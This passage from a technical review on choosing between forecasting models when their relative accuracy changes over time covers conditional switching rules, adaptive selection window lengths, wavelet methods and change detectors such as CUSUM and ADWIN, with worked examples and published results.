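| Selection rule | Stable rankings | Unstable rankings |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample fit | 73% | 2% |
| One-step error | 77% | 21% |
| Matched horizon | 82% | 14% |
| All horizons | 83% | 50% |

Every rule usually beat the average on the stable series, but on the unstable ones the best rule only matched it and the others usually did worse. The thousands of comparisons are not independent, because the pools overlap and all use the same series, but the pattern is what the condition predicts.

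The gain is more modest. On the stable series, the typical error was 5.4% with the all-horizons rule and 5.9% with the equal-weight average. On the unstable series, it was 8.3% with both. Choosing one method for all the series in a group did almost as well as choosing for each series separately, with errors of 5.4% on the stable series and 8.4% on the unstable series.

Part of the gain on the stable series came from avoiding obviously unsuitable methods. Many of these series were seasonal, and the methods that ignored the season did consistently badly. For example, repeating the last value had an error of 9.8%, compared with 5.1% for Theta. The equal-weight average included those methods, while the selection rules used past errors to avoid them, but a forecaster could have left them out of the pool from the start. The study did not test choosing a method once, at month 90, and keeping it,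 so it does not measure how much the repeated choices added.

Fildes and Petropoulos also applied the same methods to a dataset with shorter records, 251 product series of 40 months each from a British maker of household and personal care goods. The rules had only 12 or 13 origins from which to choose a method. The equal-weight average had the lowest typical error, 27.8%, compared with 29.3% for the all-horizons rule and 31.4% for a single method for all products. This fits the formula, since a dozen origins are rarely enough to separate similar methods. But the test covered only two forecast origins, so it is weak evidence by itself.

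### Predicting the next loss gap

A recent average in effect forecasts that the next gap will resemble the last few. This is slow if one model is better in calm periods and another in turbulent ones, because the forecaster has to wait for the errors to show that conditions have changed. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, instead use conditions known at the origin to predict which model will do better. The forecaster first fits a regression to past loss gaps:

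loss gap at t + h = a + b zₜ + noise,

where zₜ is a condition known at t, such as a measure of financial stress. The forecaster then puts in today's value of z. If the gap is model 1's loss minus model 2's, the forecaster picks model 2 when a + bz is above a threshold c, and model 1 when it is below. The threshold is often zero, and there can be several conditions.

Suppose that model 1's loss is 1 lower than model 2's in normal months, but 4 higher in a run of ten months that follow signs of financial stress. A forecaster who always uses model 1 loses 40 more over those ten months than one who uses model 2. A forecaster who averages the last 12 gaps (model 1's loss minus model 2's) switches to model 2 after three bad months, which adds 12 to the loss, and keeps using it for ten months after the stress ends, which adds another 10, for a total of 22. A forecaster who already knows that the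 expected gap is −1 + 5z, where z is 1 under stress and 0 otherwise, switches on time in both directions and has no extra loss.

The forecaster must estimate a and b from noisy gaps. If stress is rare, the estimate of b may depend on one or two past episodes, and a third might turn out differently. The regression can work even if a model's lead doesn't last, but only if the relation between the conditions and the gap does.

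The basic rolling rule is the special case in which the forecaster leaves out z and fits only the constant a to the last W gaps, so the prediction is their average. The forecaster can instead use the recent average gap as z, and the coefficient b then measures whether leads tend to continue. If b is positive, a recent lead is a reason to favour the leader. If b is near zero, the forecaster should ignore recent performance and use the long-run winner. If b is negative, recent leaders tend to fall back.

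The draft version of the paper, Giacomini and White (2003), applied the rule to monthly forecasts of eight US economic series from 1972 to 1998, using the previous loss gap to predict the next one. For industrial production one month ahead, the predicted gap always favoured a regression with many inputs and coefficients shrunk towards zero over a simple autoregression, so the rule would never have switched. The coefficients used to predict the gap were estimated from the whole period, so this result does not show how accurate a forecaster using the rule at the time would have been.

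Granziera and Sekhposyan ran that test for US industrial production and inflation. They compared a simple autoregression with more than a hundred versions that each added one economic variable. At each origin, they regressed a rolling window of past gaps on one condition, then chose between the two models for the next forecast. The conditions included the business cycle, financial conditions, economic uncertainty and past relative performance.

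Averaged over the whole period, most of the models were about equally accurate. But their relative performance was predictable, and the versions with an economic variable mostly did better in turbulent times. Using this predictability improved forecasts considerably in many cases, especially at longer horizons, and the gains were larger when relative performance was predicted from financial conditions and past performance. However, with so many combinations of variables and conditions, some would have succeeded by luck, and there are few turbulent periods.

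The rule compares two models at a time. Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017), in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods*, extend it to larger pools by sorting the methods into ranked groups. Methods within a group have statistically indistinguishable expected performance, so when several nearly tie for best, the forecaster can pick the simplest one or the one that needs the least computation.

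Giacomini and White designed the rule to follow a significance test of whether the gap is predictable. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* disputes that test. The test's null hypothesis is that the two forecasts have the same expected loss at every date. Under squared error, two different forecasts meet this condition only if the expected outcome is always exactly halfway between them, and the paper shows that this cannot happen when the forecaster estimates the models on rolling windows. The objection matters less for the decision rule, because a forecaster can judge the rule by the accuracy of its choices.

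### When switching improves on both models

Zhu and Timmermann (2021), in *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models*, work out when this kind of switching beats keeping either model. Suppose the outcome is y = βx + ε, where x is a predictor that averages zero. A small model always forecasts zero, and a large one forecasts βx. Ignoring the error in estimating β, the small model's loss minus the large one's is

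β²x² + 2βxε.

The first term always favours the large model. The small model can do better only when the second term is negative enough to outweigh the first, which requires a shock opposite in sign to the large model's forecast. A condition z is therefore useful if it helps to predict the product xε, even if it cannot predict the shock ε itself. Switching between the models can help even if the process does not change over time, but the gap must be predictable and its expected value must change sign as z varies, because switching gains nothing if one model is better under all conditions.

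If z predicts xε, then the effect of x on the outcome depends on z. The forecaster could therefore add the product of x and z to the large model instead of switching. In simulations, adding the product gave errors 5% to 10% lower than switching did when z was very informative, but slightly higher when z was weak, because the expanded model had more coefficients to estimate. The forecaster also cannot add the product when the forecasts come from a survey or another institution and the inputs are not visible.

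The simulations also show how informative z has to be. Zhu and Timmermann used 100 observations to fit the models, 100 more to fit the regression for the gap, and 200 to test the forecasts. The table shows the change in mean squared error from switching when x explains about a quarter of the variance of the outcome:

| Correlation between z and xε | Compared with large model | Compared with small model | Compared with equal-weight average |
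|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −13.5% | −32.9% | −18.9% |
| 0.38 | −4.7% | −25.9% | −10.7% |
| 0.19 | +0.4% | −21.9% | −5.9% |
| 0.06 | +1.5% | −21.2% | −4.9% |

The large gains over the small model come mostly from using the large model, not from timing the switches well. The large model's error was 22% lower than the small one's, and the regression's constant was enough to identify it as the better model. Compared with always using the large model, switching helped only when z was fairly strongly correlated with xε. The main argument for trying it is that it did little harm when z was useless.

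Results on real data were mixed. Zhu and Timmermann first switched between the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts of US inflation and the average forecast from a survey of professional forecasters, using data from 1968 to 2014. They fitted the regression to the last 40 quarters. The most useful condition was the average loss gap over the last four quarters, the same kind of information that the basic rolling rule uses. With this condition, switching had a mean squared error 7% lower than the Federal Reserve's forecasts at horizons of three and four quarters, and it clearly beat the survey at all horizons.

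When the condition was the unemployment gap (roughly, how far unemployment is from its normal level), the result depended on which inflation figures were used to judge the forecasts. Switching had at least 10% less error than either set of forecasts when judged against the figures available in December 2020. It was about as accurate as the Federal Reserve and 17% to 23% better than the survey when judged against the figures published two quarters after each forecast period. The figures published after two quarters are the fairer test, because a forecaster in 1990 could not have computed losses from data revised decades later.

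Stock returns were harder. For quarterly returns on the S&P 500 index from 1967 to 2019, the small model was a constant average return, and each of 17 large models added one predictor. The constant beat 16 of the 17. With the unemployment gap as the condition, switching improved on the large model for ten predictors and was never more than 1% worse. But it improved on the constant for only three. For the other 14, the forecaster would have done at least as well by choosing the constant once and keeping it. An equal-weight average of the 17 large models' forecasts had an error 2.3% below the constant's. Switching between that average and the constant did about as well as the average alone.

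## How long the selection window should be

A longer selection window averages out more noise but includes older losses, which may come from conditions that no longer hold. The best length balances these two sources of error. It depends on how fast the models' relative performance changes, which the forecaster doesn't know, so several methods try to infer it from the losses.

### The tradeoff

A forecaster can estimate the current expected loss gap, Δₜ, by averaging the observed gaps from the last W periods. If the noise is independent across periods and the gap is measured in units of its standard deviation, this average has a sampling error of about 1/√W. It also has a staleness error, because the expected gap may have changed within the window. This error is at most the largest absolute difference between Δₜ and any earlier expected gap Δₛ in the window.

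The two errors together limit the extra loss from choosing the wrong model, because that loss is never larger than the error in the estimated gap. For example, if the true gap is 0.5 and the forecaster picks the worse model, the extra loss is 0.5. The estimated gap must have had the wrong sign for the forecaster to pick that model, so it was off by at least 0.5.

Now suppose the expected gap moves by at most D per period. The oldest gap in the window is then at most (W − 1)D away from the current one, so the total error is at most about

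WD + 1/√W.

Adding one period to the window W raises the first term by D and lowers the second by about 1/(2W^1.5). The total is smallest when these two changes are equal, which happens at W = (2D)^(−2/3) and gives a total of about 1.9 × D^(1/3).

| Drift per period, D | Best window | Error at that window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 0.41 |
| 0.001 | 63 | 0.19 |
| 0.0001 | 292 | 0.09 |

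If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times longer and the error is half as large. Han and colleagues note that no method can achieve an error of smaller order than D^(1/3) when the only assumption is that the drift is at most D.

The window length only has to be roughly right. Compared with the best length, a window twice as long raises the total by 14%, one that is half as long raises it by 11%, and one that is four times as long raises it by 67%. A coarse list of lengths such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 is therefore enough, since every length from 1 to 256 is within a factor of two of one on the list.

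The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the gap moves in the same direction every period, whereas random movements partly cancel. Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, derive the error for a parameter that follows a random walk, and the same arithmetic applies to an average of loss gaps. If the random steps have typical size s, the expected squared error is about Ws²/3 + 1/W, and the best window is √3/s. For s = 0.01 that is 173 periods, compared with 14 in the worst case, so the best length depends on the pattern of the drift as well as its speed.

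The best window length also depends on the number of observations per period. With n loss gaps per period, the sampling error over W periods is 1/√(nW), and the best W is inversely proportional to the cube root of n, so having eight gaps per period instead of one would halve the best window length.

### A window that adapts to the losses

Han and colleagues estimate both errors for every possible window and choose the window with the lowest sum. They adapt a statistical method, due to Goldenshluger and Lepski, for deciding how much to smooth a curve. For two models, the procedure is as follows:

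1. For each length W, compute avg(W), the average of all loss gaps in the last W periods.
2. Compute an allowance for noise, noise(W) = v√(2 ln(2/p)/n) + 8M ln(2/p)/(3(n − 1)). Here n is the number of gaps in the window, v is their standard deviation, M is the width of the range in which a gap can lie, and p is a small probability that the allowance is too low. If there is only one gap, the allowance is M.
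3. For every shorter window V, compute |avg(W) − avg(V)| − noise(W) − noise(V). The largest of these values is shift(W), or zero if none is positive.
4. Choose the window with the lowest shift(W) + noise(W). If its average gap is positive, pick the second model, and otherwise pick the first.

Nobody can observe the staleness error directly, so the third step compares windows of different lengths. Shorter windows contain less stale data. If a long window's average loss differs from a short one's by more than noise can explain, the long window probably includes losses from before a change.

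Here is an invented example with three windows and 25 loss gaps a month. The gaps have a standard deviation of 2, p is 0.1, and the term with M is left out:

| Window | Gaps | Average gap | Noise | Shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25 | 1.1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 4 months | 100 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 16 months | 400 | −0.3 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The 16-month average is 1.2 below the four-month average, and noise can explain only 0.73 of that difference. The procedure chooses the four-month window and picks the second model, whereas averaging over all 16 months would have led it to pick the first.

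### Why the chosen window is close to the best one

Han and colleagues prove an oracle inequality, which compares a procedure with an "oracle" that knows the best setting in advance. Let stale(W) be the true staleness error of window W, which the forecaster can't see. With high probability, the gap estimated from the chosen window differs from Δₜ by at most three times the smallest value of stale(W) + noise(W) over all windows.

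Suppose the noise allowances hold, so that every avg(W) is within stale(W) + noise(W) of Δₜ. Two averages can then differ by at most the sum of their staleness errors and noise allowances. The third step subtracts the allowances, which leaves at most the two staleness errors. A shorter window is never staler than a longer one that contains it, so shift(W) is at most 2 stale(W).

Let C be the chosen window and W any other. If W is longer than C, then C is no staler than W, and its error is at most

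stale(W) + noise(C) ≤ stale(W) + [shift(C) + noise(C)].

Since C has the lowest sum, the part in brackets is at most shift(W) + noise(W), which is at most 2 stale(W) + noise(W). The error is therefore at most 3 stale(W) + noise(W).

If W is shorter than C, C may reach too far back. But the third step compared avg(C) and avg(W) directly, so they differ by at most shift(C) + noise(C) + noise(W). As before, shift(C) + noise(C) is at most 2 stale(W) + noise(W). Since avg(W) differs from Δₜ by at most stale(W) + noise(W), avg(C) differs from Δₜ by at most 3 stale(W) + 3 noise(W).

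A last step replaces the estimated allowance with one based on the true variance, which introduces a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of periods. If a change-point occurred K periods ago and the process has been stable since, the procedure does nearly as well as a forecaster who knew to use exactly K periods. If the gap drifts by at most D per period, the procedure achieves an error of order D^(1/3) without needing D as an input.

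A factor of three is still large, and the inequality guarantees only that the procedure comes close to a good window. The procedure can beat a fixed window over a long period only by using different lengths at different dates, and the theorem doesn't show that it will.

### A separate window for each pair

Han and colleagues apply the procedure to the difference between two models' losses instead of estimating each loss separately. Suppose a volatile quarter adds 5 to both losses. If each loss were estimated separately, the procedure would shorten both windows because both losses have shifted. The difference between them hasn't changed, so comparing the models can still use older data.

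The gap between similar models is also less noisy, as the previous section showed. Han and colleagues use this to prove a stronger result for squared error when the input distribution stays fixed. If one candidate is already close to the best possible forecast, the extra loss n observations after a change-point is roughly proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

When each pair of models has its own window, there is no common score for ranking a larger pool, and the results can be circular. Model A might beat B over four months and B might beat C over a year, while C beats A over two months. Han and colleagues therefore choose a model by knockout tournament, which takes nine comparisons in four rounds for ten candidates. In each round the best remaining model can lose to a slightly worse one, and these small drops in quality can add up, so the guarantee weakens as the number of rounds grows.

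Capponi and colleagues also compare models in pairs, but their procedure, ATOMS (Adaptive Tournament Model Selection), uses a different tournament. Each round, they draw one remaining model at random as the pivot and compare it with every other remaining model. The models that beat the pivot advance, and if none does, the pivot wins the tournament. The expected number of comparisons is still proportional to the number of candidate models.

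The errors no longer add up over the rounds. Suppose the best model is eliminated because it fails to beat pivot P. The eventual winner is then either P or a model that beat P directly, so at most two comparisons separate the winner from the best model. The guarantee still weakens with the logarithm of the pool size, because more comparisons make it more likely that a noise allowance fails.

ATOMS also has a more general theory, which allows the input distribution to change and uses only data from before the period being forecast. Even a one-period window then has a staleness error, since conditions can change between the last observation and the next.

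### Results on real data

Han and colleagues tested their procedure on two real datasets, comparing it with fixed selection windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods. The first dataset covers 118,883 machine-learning papers posted to arXiv over 200 weeks. The task was to estimate each week's share of deep-learning papers, identified by words such as "neural" in the abstract. The five candidates were averages over the latest 1 to 256 weeks of training data, and they compared these using only five papers from each week. The second dataset is the Dubai apartment price data from the first section, with ten candidates and 192 months.

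| Selection window | arXiv topics (error × 1,000) | Dubai prices (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive procedure avoided the worst window lengths on both datasets but did not beat the best fixed window on either. Its error was 41% higher than the best fixed window's on the arXiv data and 3% higher on the Dubai data. These percentages are not comparable, because the Dubai errors include noise that no model could predict and the arXiv errors do not. A fixed window of 16 periods would have matched the adaptive procedure on both datasets.

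Han and colleagues attribute the difference in the best window length to the pattern of change, which was slow for the topics and abrupt for the prices. The number of observations probably matters too. Dubai averaged around 200 sales a month for comparing the models, so even one month gave a fairly precise estimate, while the five papers available each week did not.

In simulations, the adaptive procedure did better than every fixed window when the true mean changed often and the noise was low. With ten times the noise variance, long fixed windows were more stable and the adaptive procedure was only competitive. It also performed similarly to the long windows when nothing changed. This fits the theory, because an adaptive window can respond only to changes that stand out from the noise.

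### How well the assumptions fit forecasting

To choose a model for a given month in Dubai, Han and colleagues compared the candidates on some of that month's sales. They had trained the candidates on others, and they used the remaining sales from the month for the final test. This is a reasonable way to value an apartment today from other recent sales, but a forecaster can't measure the candidates' losses on a period that hasn't happened yet.

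For forecasts h periods ahead, the delay in observing new errors raises the bound on staleness error to (W − 1 + h)D. The error bound rises by hD for every window, so the best window under steady drift stays the same. After an abrupt change, no window contains useful information until the first new errors arrive. ATOMS avoids using future data but cannot remove this delay.

The theory also assumes that data from different periods are independent. Capponi and colleagues show that their results extend to some dependent series, in which a hidden state such as the business cycle links the periods and the observations are independent given that state. Loss gaps from overlapping long-horizon forecasts do not generally meet this condition. With the previous section's correlation of 0.5 between successive gaps, the sampling error of a long average is √3 times the value the formula gives. The procedure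 will then treat chance runs as shifts and choose windows that are too short, although the best window for such data is about 44% longer than for independent gaps.

Another assumption is that losses are bounded, but squared error has no upper limit. Han and colleagues point out that the losses need only be light-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are very rare, though this adds a logarithmic factor. But sales during a promotion or returns in a market crash may not be light-tailed, and one huge loss can then dominate the average.

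The constants are a larger practical problem. For a pool of m models after t periods, the theorem requires p to be the total failure probability divided by 3m²t. For the last month of the Dubai data and a total failure probability of 10%, p would be less than two in a million. Han and colleagues instead set p to 0.1 and M to zero in all their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't cover the procedure they tested. Using the theorem's value of p would alone have more than doubled the main noise term.

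With a single loss per period, as in many forecasting problems, neither choice of constants works well. The twelve months of losses for models A and B in the first section are an example. With M at zero, the noise allowance for a single gap is zero, so the procedure always chooses a one-month window. If the losses can instead range from 0 to 5, M is 10. With p set by the theory for a total failure probability of 10%, the allowance is then 10 for one month and about 18 for twelve, and the procedure again uses only the last month. The procedure is better suited to problems with many losses per period, such as forecasts for hundreds of shops.

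### Fixed windows, discounting and tuning

A fixed window needs no constants and is easy to explain, but the right length can change. Capponi and colleagues found that even within one dataset of stock returns, the best fixed length ranged from 32 months in one recession to the full history in another. A moderate length limits the harm from this, as the 16-period window did for both of Han and colleagues' datasets.

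A forecaster can compare discounting with a fixed window by using the discounted average's effective sample size, which is the number of losses in an equally noisy plain average. If the weights wᵢ sum to 1, this is 1/Σwᵢ². For a discount factor of δ, it is (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), which gives the previous section's figure of 19 for δ = 0.9. The losses have an average age of nine periods in both this discounted average and the plain 19-period one, so if the gap drifts steadily in one direction, the two have the same staleness error as well as the same noise.

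After an abrupt change, the discounted average reacts sooner than the plain window but takes longer to drop the old losses completely. If two models suddenly swap places, the expected discounted average changes sign after seven periods, compared with ten for the plain window. After 19 periods the plain window contains only new losses, while the old ones still have 14% of the weight in the discounted average.

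*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) gives a theory of such weights for rolling-origin evaluation. Its bound on the extra loss from selection has a drift part, which is a weighted average of how far each test period is from the target date, and a noise part proportional to √(Σwᵢ²). Equal weights on K test periods minimise the noise part, but the drift part grows with the length of the record until the bound is uninformative. Putting all the weight on the latest period minimises the drift part but multiplies the noise part by √K compared with equal weights. As in the simple tradeoff, having more observations per period favours putting more weight on recent periods.

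Baranovski's two applications show when the two extremes, weighting all past periods equally and using only the latest one, fail. In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983, and equal weights were slow to pick up the change. Using only the latest period was worst with small samples and best with large ones. In sixteen years of US flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons. Selection by the latest period kept switching predictors in response to changes that didn't last, and equal weights did best once there were at least 250 flights a month. Discounting older periods at a rate fixed in advance was never the worst of the three methods.

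Weights that depend only on age work poorly when changes recur. When forecasting next winter's delays, last winter's losses may be more relevant than last summer's. Baranovski notes that the right weights then depend on the pattern of change, which the forecaster must know or estimate.

A forecaster can also tune the window length on earlier origins. Suppose the forecaster has 120 months of stored forecasts and is choosing between windows of 6 and 24 months. At each of the last 60 origins with known outcomes, the forecaster repeats the selection with both lengths, using only the errors available at that origin. The forecaster then adopts the length whose chosen models had the lower total loss. As with models, the comparison is fair only if both lengths are scored on the same dates.

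This avoids using future data, but someone must still choose the length of the selection window, here 60 origins. Artemova, Blasques and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in *On the use of flexible rolling-window estimation and forecasting* when they tune weights for training data. Starting the tuning period earlier provides more forecast errors for choosing the weights but leaves less data for fitting the model at the first origins.

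Tuning is also noisier than you would expect from the number of origins. If the two lengths lead to the same model at 50 of the 60 origins, their losses there are identical, and only the other ten origins help show which length is better. By the formula in the previous section, ten comparisons are rarely enough. But the error changes slowly around the best length, so an unclear result usually means that the choice doesn't matter much.

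### Averaging and wavelets

Instead of choosing one window length, the forecaster can run the selection with several, such as 4, 12 and 36 months, and average the resulting forecasts. Averaging makes no difference when all three windows select the same model. When they select different models, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the three squared errors. The average forecast can be less accurate than the one from the best window, but the forecaster avoids relying entirely on the worst window.

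Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, do without an explicit window. They use wavelets, which split a series into components of different durations. The simplest, the Haar wavelet, compares the averages of neighbouring blocks. Take the loss gaps of A and B in the last eight months of the first section's example: −1, −1, −2, −1, 1, 4, 2 and 3. The last value can be built up as follows:

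- The average of all eight gaps is 0.625.
- The average of the last four is 1.875 higher, at 2.5.
- The average of the last two is also 2.5, so it adds nothing.
- The last gap is 0.5 higher, at 3.

Baby and co-authors shrink every component towards zero by a threshold based on the noise, remove those below the threshold in size, and add up the rest to estimate the current value. Removing only the final 0.5 would give 2.5, the same estimate as a four-month window. In practice the remaining components shrink too, so the estimate doesn't usually match any single window. With Haar wavelets, the error bound is similar to that of the best adaptive window, up to logarithmic factors. Smoother wavelets can also follow a trend, which a plain average could follow only with a very short window.

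In a simulation with 500 observations of a smooth wave of changing frequency, Haar wavelets did much better than Han and colleagues' adaptive window. When the methods were not given the noise level, the mean squared error was 0.05 to 0.09 for the wavelets and 0.38 to 0.41 for the adaptive window. For a signal that jumped between 0 and 1, the adaptive window did slightly better, with errors of 0.20 to 0.21 compared with 0.24 to 0.29.

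However, the lowest noise level in these tests had a variance of only 0.013. A forecaster who used the latest observation unchanged would have had a mean squared error of 0.013, lower than any method achieved on either signal without knowing the noise level. Baby and colleagues used the constants that theory recommends for the adaptive window, so its poor results may be due more to those constants than to a weakness of windows in general.

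They also repeated the Dubai experiment with less data for comparing the models. With 1% of the sales, or around ten a month, the Haar method had an error of 0.072 and the adaptive window 0.079. With 5%, the adaptive window had a slightly lower error than the Haar method, 0.072 compared with 0.074. This suggests that wavelets help most when comparison data are scarce. The experiment again used data from the month to be predicted. They also appear to have estimated each model's loss separately, which would lose the advantage of comparing models in pairs.

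With wavelets, the user chooses a wavelet instead of a window. A smoother wavelet beat Haar in most of the simulations but did worse on the Dubai data, where prices changed abruptly. Baby and colleagues have no general rule for choosing a wavelet. Without an explicit window, it is also harder to see which past losses led to a decision.

### Choosing the training window instead

Much of the research on window length concerns the training window, where the tradeoff is similar but the best length depends on the model. In a stylised example by Capponi and colleagues, the true relation drifts by η per period, and the best training window is of order η^(−1/2) for a straight line and η^(−3/5) for a flexible curve. Ignoring constants, a drift of 0.0001 gives 100 periods for the line and 251 for the curve. A selection window is used to compare the forecasts of all the models, so its best length is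 not tied to any single model in this way.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* compares longer and shorter training windows in a way that resembles Han and colleagues' third step, but it uses the comparison only as a yes-or-no test for a shift.

Hirano and Wright study the use of cross-validation to choose the training window. They reserve the last part of the sample, try different start dates for the training data, and keep the date that gives the lowest forecast error on the reserved part. That error is noisy because the reserved part is short. Starting too early can also be much more harmful than starting too late, or the reverse, depending on the size of the break in the series.

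Their alternative, "Laplace" cross-validation, gives each start date a weight of exp(−C/2σ²), where C is the total squared error on the reserved part and σ² is the noise variance. The forecaster then uses the weighted average of the start dates as the start of a single window. In one simulation, they estimated the current mean of a series from 100 independent observations, reserving the last ten. The mean either stayed constant or jumped once, by one standard deviation of the noise. The table shows the mean squared error multiplied by 100:

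| Change in the mean | Ordinary cross-validation | Laplace version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| After 25 observations | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| After 50 observations | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| After 75 observations | 7.6 | 16.7 |

With no change in the series, using all 100 observations would give an error of 1. Choosing the window by ordinary cross-validation made this part of the error more than four times as large. Averaging reduced the increase, but it pulled the start date towards the middle of the sample and did badly after a late break, when a forecaster most needs a short window.

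Hirano and Wright found little benefit on real data when they forecast 210 quarterly US economic series one quarter ahead with a simple autoregression. Compared with using the full history, choosing the window by ordinary cross-validation raised the error by 1.7% on average, and raised it for more than three quarters of the series. The Laplace version lowered the error by 0.5% on average. One simple model of quarterly data is a narrow test, but it shows that searching for a window can easily add more error than it removes.

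Other methods estimate the forecast error of each window without a reserved sample. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) develops one for factor-augmented regressions, which forecast using a few common factors that summarise a large set of economic series. The forecaster first makes a reference forecast from a long pilot window, allowing the coefficients to follow a linear trend up to the present, and then chooses the window whose ordinary forecast is closest to this reference.

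The criterion has to account for errors in the estimated factors, which also depend on the window. Djogbenou's theory assumes smooth change, and the evidence comes from simulations, in which the method reduced forecast errors substantially. Hirano and Wright tried an earlier version, for regressions without estimated factors, on the 210 series, and its average error was 0.3% higher than with the full history. The pilot window must also be much longer than the windows being compared, so the forecaster still has to choose its length by other means.

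## Selecting models around a change-point

Suppose two models are compared by their average difference in loss over the last W observations. If the worse model suddenly becomes the better one, this average usually still favours the previously better model until half of those observations come from after the change. If the expected difference, defined as the current model's loss minus its rival's, jumps from −Δ to Δ, this delay adds about ΔW/2 to the total loss.

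In the example of models A and B, the change starts in month 9. A forecaster using a four-month window switches to B in month 11, because the gaps from months 7 to 10 (−2, −1, 1 and 4) have a positive average. With an eight-month window, the models tie for month 12, so a forecaster who keeps the current model in a tie doesn't switch until month 13. The delay adds 5 to the total loss with the shorter window and 10 with the longer one.

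After half a window of new errors, the forecaster is still as likely to pick the worse model as the better one. Picking the better model 95% of the time takes about W/2 + 0.82√W × s/Δ new errors, where W is the window length, Δ is the average gap between the models' errors, and s is the standard deviation of that gap. With a 36-month window and an average gap of half a standard deviation, that is 28 months instead of 18. The delay also depends on the size of the old lead. If the rival used to be behind by 2 and is now ahead by 0.5, new errors must fill 80% of the window before the expected average gap changes sign.

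### Detecting a change and starting again

A short window reduces the delay, but it makes the choice noisier in all the months when nothing changes. Detect-and-reset tries to avoid this by using a long record in stable periods and cutting it after a change:

1. After each outcome, compute the loss gap and update a detector.
2. If there is no alarm, choose a model from all the gaps since the last reset.
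3. If there is an alarm, estimate when the change began, discard the earlier gaps and choose from the rest.

The classic detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. With gₜ as the latest gap, the forecaster computes

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + gₜ − a)

and raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a threshold. The best allowance a is halfway between the expected gaps before and after the change, so it is zero for a gap that reverses with equal size. While the current model is ahead, negative gaps keep returning the sum to zero. After a reversal, the sum grows by about Δ per period, however long the earlier record is.

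For A and B, with an allowance of zero, the sum stays at 0 through month 8 and is then 1, 5, 7 and 10 in months 9 to 12. A threshold of 4 gives an alarm after month 10. The sum was last at zero in month 8, so the change is estimated to start in month 9. The forecaster discards the first eight gaps and picks B for month 11, as early as with the four-month window.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, does not need an allowance. It splits the record at every possible date into n₀ older and n₁ newer values. For values between 0 and 1, the basic version drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

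√[½(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)],

where n is the total number of values and δ controls the risk of a false alarm. The limit is cautious because it assumes only that the values are bounded. Suppose the gaps of A and B can lie between −5 and 5. The last four average 3.9 more than the first eight, but with δ = 0.05 the limit is about 11, more than the whole range. A difference of 3.9 would need about 62 months of data on each side to cause an alarm. The adaptive windows in the previous section make similar comparisons but need no alarm, because they choose a window afresh at every date.

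### False alarms, missed changes and delay

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. The table shows this tradeoff for CUSUM when the current model leads by half a standard deviation and the lead then reverses. The figures come from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed gaps:

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Average periods until a false alarm | Average delay after the reversal |
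|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4 |
| 3 | 119 | 6 |
| 4 | 338 | 8 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 |

Accepting two more periods of delay makes false alarms about three times rarer, which is worthwhile. The trade-off is much worse when the models are similar. With the false-alarm rate fixed at one in 338 periods, the average delay is 23 periods when one model leads by a quarter of a standard deviation and 70 when it leads by a tenth. A smaller lead means less loss per period, but the delay is so much longer that the total loss is higher, at about 7 standard deviations for the smallest lead and 4 for the largest. In monthly data, 70 periods is almost six years. The models may well have swapped places again by then, in which case the detector would have missed the change altogether.

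A false alarm discards some data and will probably also make the forecaster switch to the worse model, because the errors that remain after the reset are the ones that caused the alarm, and they exaggerate the rival's performance. In a pool of ten models, the current one has nine rivals, so false alarms can be up to nine times as frequent as with a single rival.

Kwak, Jung and Park (2027), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, measured these failures on eight real datasets. They applied ADWIN to the squared error of a single model and retrained the model after each alarm. They then checked whether the alarms fell in periods when the error of an unretrained copy was about to rise. About 52% of ADWIN's alarms did, compared with 48% of the retraining dates on a fixed schedule, so the alarms were only slightly better timed than the scheduled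 retraining. ADWIN raised no alarm in 76% of the episodes of rising error, while the schedule missed 58%, partly because it retrained more often.

Many of those episodes were probably ordinary fluctuations, which a change detector should ignore. Kwak and colleagues' own method, PILOT, learns from past errors to predict when the average error will rise. Its precision was 71%, but the test favours PILOT because it measures much the same thing that PILOT learned to predict. Better evidence comes from a comparison using a simple linear forecasting model. On seven of the eight datasets, retraining at the times PILOT chose gave a lower forecast error than the same number of evenly spaced retrainings. Choosing when to retrain can therefore improve forecasts, but a general-purpose change detector does not necessarily identify the right times.

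### Monitoring one model or the gap

Detectors often monitor a single model's errors. Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025) propose this in *Online Detection of Forecast Model Inadequacies Using Forecast Errors* because changes are hard to identify by modelling the process directly, especially as models become more complex. Monitoring errors is a sensible way to find out that a model needs attention, but it does not show whether another model would do better.

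A rise in the variance of the shocks adds the same amount to every model's expected squared error. A detector on any one model's losses may then raise an alarm, although the expected gaps between models have not changed. Conversely, if B improves and A's losses stay the same, a detector on A's losses has no change to detect, even if B is now the better model.

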